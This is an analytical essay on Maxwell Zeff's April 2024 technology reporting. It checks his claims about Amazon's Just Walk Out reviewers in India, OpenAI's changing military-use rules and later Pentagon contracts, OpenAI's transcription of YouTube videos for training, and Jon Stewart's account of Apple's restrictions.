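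On 2 April 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Amazon was removing its Just Walk Out system from its Fresh grocery stores in the United States. Zeff's *Amazon Ditches ‘Just Walk Out’ Checkouts at Its Grocery Stores* aggregated that report. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed to him that Dash Carts, trolleys with a built-in scanner and screen, would replace the system. Readers remembered the story for Zeff's statement that the system had relied on more than 1,000 people in India "watching and labeling videos". In the Quartz copy he continued: "The cashiers were simply moved off-site, and they watched you as you shopped."

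The number was almost a year old when the claim went viral. The Information had published it in May 2023, and it described the situation in mid-2022. Theo Wayt, a reporter at the site, restated the finding there, writing that more than 1,000 people in India had jobs that included labelling images and video to train the system and "double-checking some transactions". Amazon disputed the exact number but acknowledged both kinds of work. Wayt complained that online media had distorted the finding as it spread, and noted that hardly anyone had cared in 2023, when people were still amazed by chatbots.

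The 2023 report also gave a second figure, about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales in 2022. Its meaning depends on when the reviews took place. If people looked at the video before shoppers got their receipts, they were helping with most sales, but if they labelled it days later to train the software, their work didn't affect those shoppers' bills.

Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, addressed this in an interview with Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*. He explained that the software gives each decision a confidence level and that a person may verify those below a threshold. Staff also study cases close to the threshold to learn what would have raised the software's confidence. Amazon had labelled a "significant portion" of early sales in its larger stores, but not while it was producing the receipts. When Del Rey asked him about the 700 figure,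 Kumar said that it sounded high, was not 700 "for receipts", and was "probably a combination". Some of the reviews may therefore have come before the receipt. He said people now checked only a small share of receipts, but wouldn't say how small.

Amazon published its own denial in mid-April. It called reports that the system relied on "human reviewers watching from afar" untrue, and stated that its staff "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". This rules out live watching but leaves open whether staff checked recordings. The post describes labelling as the staff's job and does not mention the pre-receipt checks that Kumar described the same month.

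Amazon had used people this way before. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022) reported that in 2020 Amazon's warehouse in Bolton, England, was introducing a stock-tracking camera system that depended on manual checks by workers in India and Costa Rica.

### Which sentences hold up

| Claim in Zeff's story | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon was replacing the system with Dash Carts in its Fresh stores | Amazon confirmed it |
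| More than 1,000 people in India watched and labelled videos | The Information supports this for mid-2022; Amazon disputed the exact number |
| They did so to ensure accurate checkouts | Partly right; they checked some sales, and much of the work was training |
| Amazon had "simply moved" its cashiers off-site | Unsupported; software produced most receipts, according to Kumar |
| They "watched you as you shopped" | Unsupported, and Amazon denied it |
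| Receipts often took hours, largely because staff were rewatching videos | Unclear; checks could cause delays, but no published figures show how many |

The last two claims are hard to reconcile. A cashier watching live would have had the bill ready when the shopper reached the door. Receipts that arrive hours later suggest that people were reviewing recordings, and only for some sales. In the same post as its denial, Amazon wrote that it was working on "faster and more reliable receipts", so the delays were probably real.

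Most of the evidence against the cashier line comes from Amazon, which wanted to keep selling the system and wouldn't release its numbers. But The Information, which had no obvious reason to play down its own scoop, also wrote of "double-checking some transactions", whereas a cashier handles every sale. On this evidence, the workers in India belong with people who check and label a machine's output, and they moved closer to doing the task themselves whenever the software's result was uncertain. How often that happened in 2022 is still unknown, and if the 700 were mostly checks made before a receipt was issued, Zeff's line would be much closer to the truth.

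Amazon bears some of the blame for the surprise. A column in The Japan Times (2024) pointed out that the company's website credited the system to "computer vision, sensor fusion and deep learning" without mentioning contractors. In a September 2023 press release, an Amazon executive had compared the technology to "magic". The ethicist Irina Raicu told Scientific American that some companies seem to treat the humans behind their automated systems as "an interim step" until the automation improves. Kumar describes the early stores similarly, but he presents the labelling as the way the automation improves.

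### How the claim spread

In response to Zeff's request for comment, Amazon gave Gizmodo a new detail, that the workers' primary role was to annotate video images to improve the underlying model. The Quartz copy doesn't include this reply, so its readers saw the line about cashiers without Amazon's response about the workers.

The textbook publisher McGraw Hill turned the story into a business lesson for students, with Zeff's article as its only listed source. The lesson quotes Amazon's reply but still teaches that "more than 1,000 cashiers" in India rang up many of the sales "instead of a fancy AI algorithm". It credits Amazon with revealing this, though the number came from The Information. Blaze Media's *Amazon grocery store with 'Just Walk Out' automation was actually supported by* says that Amazon has "admitted" to using "1,000 live workers".

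Other outlets were more careful. In *Amazon denies ‘Just Walk Out’ tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*, Wooden (2024) judged that people had probably reviewed videos after the event to get the billing right, but still wondered what the point of an automated system was if people had to look after it. Zeff's own wording also improved in the Mechanical Turks list, where he calls the people in India "reviewers".

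Some of the coverage also gave the impression that Amazon had given up on the technology. Quartz ran Zeff's follow-up on 5 April under a headline stating that Amazon had laid off almost all of the system's developers after checkout-less shopping "was nixed". Amazon had removed the system from 28 Fresh and two Whole Foods stores. It kept the system in its British grocery stores and had sold it to more than 140 other sites, including stadiums, airports and hospitals, a number it planned to more than double that year. Kumar said Amazon made the change because people doing a big weekly shop want to see a running total, which a trolley with a screen can show them. He also agreed that the trolleys cost less, because the price of Just Walk Out rises with the floor area the cameras cover. In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close its Fresh and Go stores, but continued to sell Just Walk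 Out to other businesses.

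## Stories about rules: military use, training data and the FTC

In the first eleven days of April 2024, while his Just Walk Out story was spreading, Zeff published three short pieces about what technology companies allow and forbid. They covered OpenAI's rules on military use, YouTube's ban on downloading its videos, and Apple's control over a television programme it was paying for. Quartz credits all three to him.

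### Microsoft's slide and OpenAI's military ban

The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) described slides Microsoft had shown in October 2023 at a Pentagon training seminar on AI. One bullet point suggested using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training "battle management systems", programs that give commanders an overview of the fighting so they can coordinate artillery, airstrikes and troop movements. The idea was probably that DALL-E would generate large numbers of fake aerial pictures of, say, tank columns, so that the military's software could learn to spot real ones. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had done contract work for OpenAI, doubted this would work, because image generators couldn't yet draw the right number of fingers.

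OpenAI's rules at the time of the seminar appeared to forbid it. Until 10 January 2024 they banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, such as "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that a rewrite had removed the military example. The new rules banned users from harming themselves or others, for example by developing or using weapons. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It told Army Technology that it was unclear whether the old word "military" allowed such work. No public evidence connects the rewrite to the crisis over Altman's firing less than two months earlier.

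Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, pointed out to The Intercept that a ban on weapons leaves room for military work that doesn't directly involve weapons. The DALL-E proposal is a good example, because software that learns to recognise tanks from fake pictures isn't a weapon, though it may help someone aim one. The old rule would have excluded this use, but OpenAI could argue that the new rule allows it or that it doesn't.

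None of this mattered much if the Pentagon bought the tool through Microsoft's Azure service. Microsoft told The Intercept that its own usage policies would apply to such a sale. The Pentagon was already using this route. DefenseScoop's *AI models will soon be trained with data from Pentagon’s technical information* reported that a spokesperson confirmed in June 2023, while OpenAI's ban was in force, that the department's research library would experiment with OpenAI's models through Microsoft. In March 2026, Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* recounted a Microsoft spokesperson's later confirmation that the service became available to the US government in 2023 under Microsoft's terms. So the ban apparently didn't cover sales through Microsoft. That conclusion rests mostly on Microsoft's word, since OpenAI cited its policies in an April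 2024 statement but didn't say whether they bound Microsoft's customers.

Zeff's *Microsoft Pitched the US Military on Using Azure OpenAI’s DALL-E for Battle* credits The Intercept in its first sentence and correctly notes that Microsoft wasn't held to OpenAI's mission. He asked both companies for comment, but they mostly sent the same sentences they had sent The Intercept, whereas Amazon's reply about Just Walk Out had given him a new detail. He added background on Israel's use of AI in Gaza and on former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's drone company.

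Zeff's most important omission was Microsoft's statement that it had pitched the idea but hadn't begun the work. He quoted the company calling it a "potential" use, but ended by saying that the partnership let OpenAI "sell its world-leading AI to the American military". OpenAI had told The Intercept that it had sold the Pentagon nothing. Other omissions favoured the companies. The Intercept noted that Microsoft had called the use "common" on its slide, and that OpenAI, which said it had no part in Microsoft's presentation, also presented at the event. The Intercept also disclosed that it was suing both companies for using its journalism without permission, which Zeff's readers would have wanted to know.

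### OpenAI's Pentagon contracts

No known report shows the military using DALL-E in this way, but US Africa Command, a combatant command, did buy access to other OpenAI tools later that year, again through Microsoft. In a document dated 30 September 2024, it justified buying Microsoft's cloud services partly because they included these tools, which it considered essential to its mission. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Makes First Confirmed OpenAI Purchase for War-Fighting Forces* (2024) put the value of the purchase at under $15 million. OpenAI replied that it had no partnership with the command and referred questions to Microsoft.

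In 2025 OpenAI began working directly for the Pentagon. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses documents from a freedom of information lawsuit to describe contracts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that July. Each contract was worth up to $200 million and covered prototypes with uses from logistics to "warfighting".

The Pentagon then wanted to use the companies' models for anything lawful. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* explained that this would stop OpenAI from setting its own limits for moral or technical reasons. Anthropic insisted on barring domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and its talks with the Pentagon collapsed on 27 February 2026. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks.

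OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company won't allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language it published is looser. It permits "all lawful purposes" and rules out independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The clause on high-stakes decisions has a similar condition. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025), its rules for users in general, bar automating high-stakes national security decisions without human review, whether or not the law requires that review.

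OpenAI has three main answers to this objection:

- The contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change wouldn't loosen it. The published text does give a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but the words "Department policy" in the key clause have no date.
- The models run only in the cloud, and a fully autonomous weapon would need one on board. This is a real restriction on weapons that steer themselves. It does less about planning, and Khlaaf had argued in 2024 that AI used to plan operations still affects where weapons go.
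- OpenAI runs its own safety software and has cleared staff involved, so it can check how the military uses the models. Outsiders can't test this on a classified network.

On 2 March OpenAI added a clause against deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. This is the clearest of the published limits, though it too begins by referring to "applicable laws".

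A dispute over the contract's wording followed in September. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) published part of a contract document calling for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom turn down a request. OpenAI said this was a draft, that it had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract didn't contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, told The Intercept hours later to disregard this, and days later said it wasn't the final one. The matching passage in the February contract is blacked out. The evidence doesn't settle what OpenAI agreed to, but by OpenAI's own account the Pentagon did ask for such models. The document doesn't specify which refusals the Pentagon wanted to reduce, and the request could be less alarming than it sounds, since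 an army needs a model that will answer routine questions about ammunition.

Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that OpenAI was one of seven companies to sign agreements with the Pentagon for classified networks on 1 May. On 31 August the Pentagon announced it was adding a military version of ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for unclassified work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that the platform already had 1.7 million users. Zeff's line about OpenAI selling to the military was premature in April 2024, but it has been accurate since the 2025 contract.

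### A million hours of YouTube

On 6 April 2024, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos with Whisper, its transcription software, and used the text to train GPT-4. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, and companies were struggling to find enough. Zeff summarized the report in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Transcribed 1 Million Hours of YouTube Videos to Train GPT-4*. Neither OpenAI nor Google, which owns YouTube, immediately answered his request for comment.

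The rule at issue was the ban on unauthorised downloading in YouTube's terms of service. Days earlier, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, had said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used YouTube videos to develop Sora, its video generator, but that doing so would be a "clear violation" (Fortune, 2024). Zeff put Mohan's remarks next to the Times report, so readers could see that YouTube's position covered transcripts as well as video. He also noted that the Times hadn't mentioned Sora.

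Breaking a site's terms is different from infringing copyright. YouTube's terms are a contract with its users, and it is up to YouTube to enforce them. It could object even to the copying of a video that nobody owns. Copyright usually belongs to whoever made the video, and it applies even to people who haven't agreed to anything. US law also allows some copying without permission as "fair use", depending on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. According to Entrepreneur's summary of the Times report, OpenAI's staff had discussed whether the transcripts might break YouTube's rules, and the company went ahead because it believed the training was fair use. Fair use is a defense to a copyright claim, but it doesn't by itself answer a complaint that OpenAI broke YouTube's terms.

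Zeff left out OpenAI's fair use argument and conflated copyright with Google's terms. Most of his story is about the terms, but near the end he wrote that the report could raise "entirely new questions about copyright law" and that Google could strengthen the fight against OpenAI. Google could sue over its terms, but it doesn't own most of what people upload, so a copyright case would normally have to come from the people who made the videos.

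He also left out that Google had done much the same thing. 9to5Google's *OpenAI used YouTube videos to train GPT-4 against platform rules* included this in its headline, and Fortune (2024) noted that Google had potentially violated its creators' copyrights. The omission matters because training on its users' videos gave Google an obvious reason not to ask a court whether such training is legal. Zeff predicted that Google was "unlikely to go quietly", and then had to report that it had not accused OpenAI of anything.

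Zeff told readers that The New York Times was itself suing OpenAI over copyright, but his DALL-E story about two days later lacked this kind of disclosure.

The wider copyright dispute continues. In June 2025, in Bartz v. Anthropic, a suit by book authors, a federal judge in California ruled that training a model on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The ruling concerned books and doesn't bind other courts, but if they take the same approach, how OpenAI obtained the videos could matter as much as how it used them. The Intercept's suit against OpenAI over its articles was still open in September 2026.

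### Jon Stewart, Apple and Lina Khan

The third story began on 1 April 2024, when the comedian Jon Stewart interviewed Lina Khan on *The Daily Show*. Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency. Stewart told her that Apple had discouraged him from interviewing her while he worked for the company. "They literally said, 'Please don't talk to her,'" he recalled, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Jon Stewart continues ‘Daily Show’ comeback with a major dig* (2024). He also said Apple wouldn't let him do a segment on AI like the one he had just broadcast.

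The story is about how Apple used its power over a show it was paying for, and no law or published policy was at issue. Apple could cancel the show, although it had given Stewart creative control, according to CNN.

Zeff's *Jon Stewart Confirms Apple Wouldn’t Let Him Do Show on AI* accurately summarised two separate complaints, but its full headline merged them into one forbidden programme about AI "With FTC Chair". Stewart had wanted Khan, the FTC chair, on the show's companion podcast, and said Apple asked him not to invite her. The headline of Fortune's *Jon Stewart says Apple refused to let him discuss artificial intelligence* (2024) kept the complaints separate with an "or". Gizmodo's "Confirms" is also too strong for one side's account. Apple didn't immediately answer Gizmodo's request for comment.

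Earlier reporting gave some support to the part about AI. In *Apple reportedly cancels Jon Stewart’s Apple TV+ show*, Morris (2023) relayed a report that Stewart and Apple had disagreed over topics related to China and AI. CNN's source added Israel, but this account also came from what Stewart had told his staff. In February 2024 Stewart gave a broader explanation, that Apple "didn't want me to say things that might get me in trouble", which Morris (2024) put in the headline of *Jon Stewart confirms Apple canceled his show*. The new information in April was the request about Khan.

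Stewart's account is some evidence that a company with an interest in AI may try to influence how its own programmes cover AI. Khan gave a related warning in the interview about decisions being concentrated in a few companies. But the account doesn't establish why Apple objected, and Stewart guessed only that the company didn't care for Khan. The government's antitrust suit against Apple doesn't clearly explain the request either, because the Justice Department had brought that suit and the FTC wasn't involved.

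Elsewhere in the interview, Khan revealed more about what the FTC wanted to do about AI. She said that the FTC and the Justice Department were examining whether companies use algorithms to fix prices. According to CNN, the agencies had recently filed a statement in a case on that subject against the casino company Caesars Entertainment. Khan's time as chair ended in January 2025, after the change of president.

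### Company rules and proposed laws

Zeff doesn't explain a proposed law in any of the three stories. The closest he comes is the copyright passage in the YouTube story, which covers existing law and is the weakest part of that story. None of the 24 headlines on the Quartz list or his items in the weekly round-ups is about an AI bill, deepfakes or elections. He did cover legal topics unrelated to AI, including age-verification laws and a federal court ruling that let investigators film the front of a house without a warrant.

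The format probably explains part of this. A company's rules are short and public. A reporter can compare them with what the company did and email its press office the same afternoon. A bill takes longer to explain, and most bills never pass. Quartz's editors may also have preferred stories about companies.

Company rules were still worth covering because companies can change them without a legislature's vote, as OpenAI did when it edited a web page to remove its ban on military use. But these stories do little to help readers judge what a government could do about such a change. Barrett, at WIRED, described Zeff's subject as AI policy, and the AI stories known to be his mostly cover company policies.
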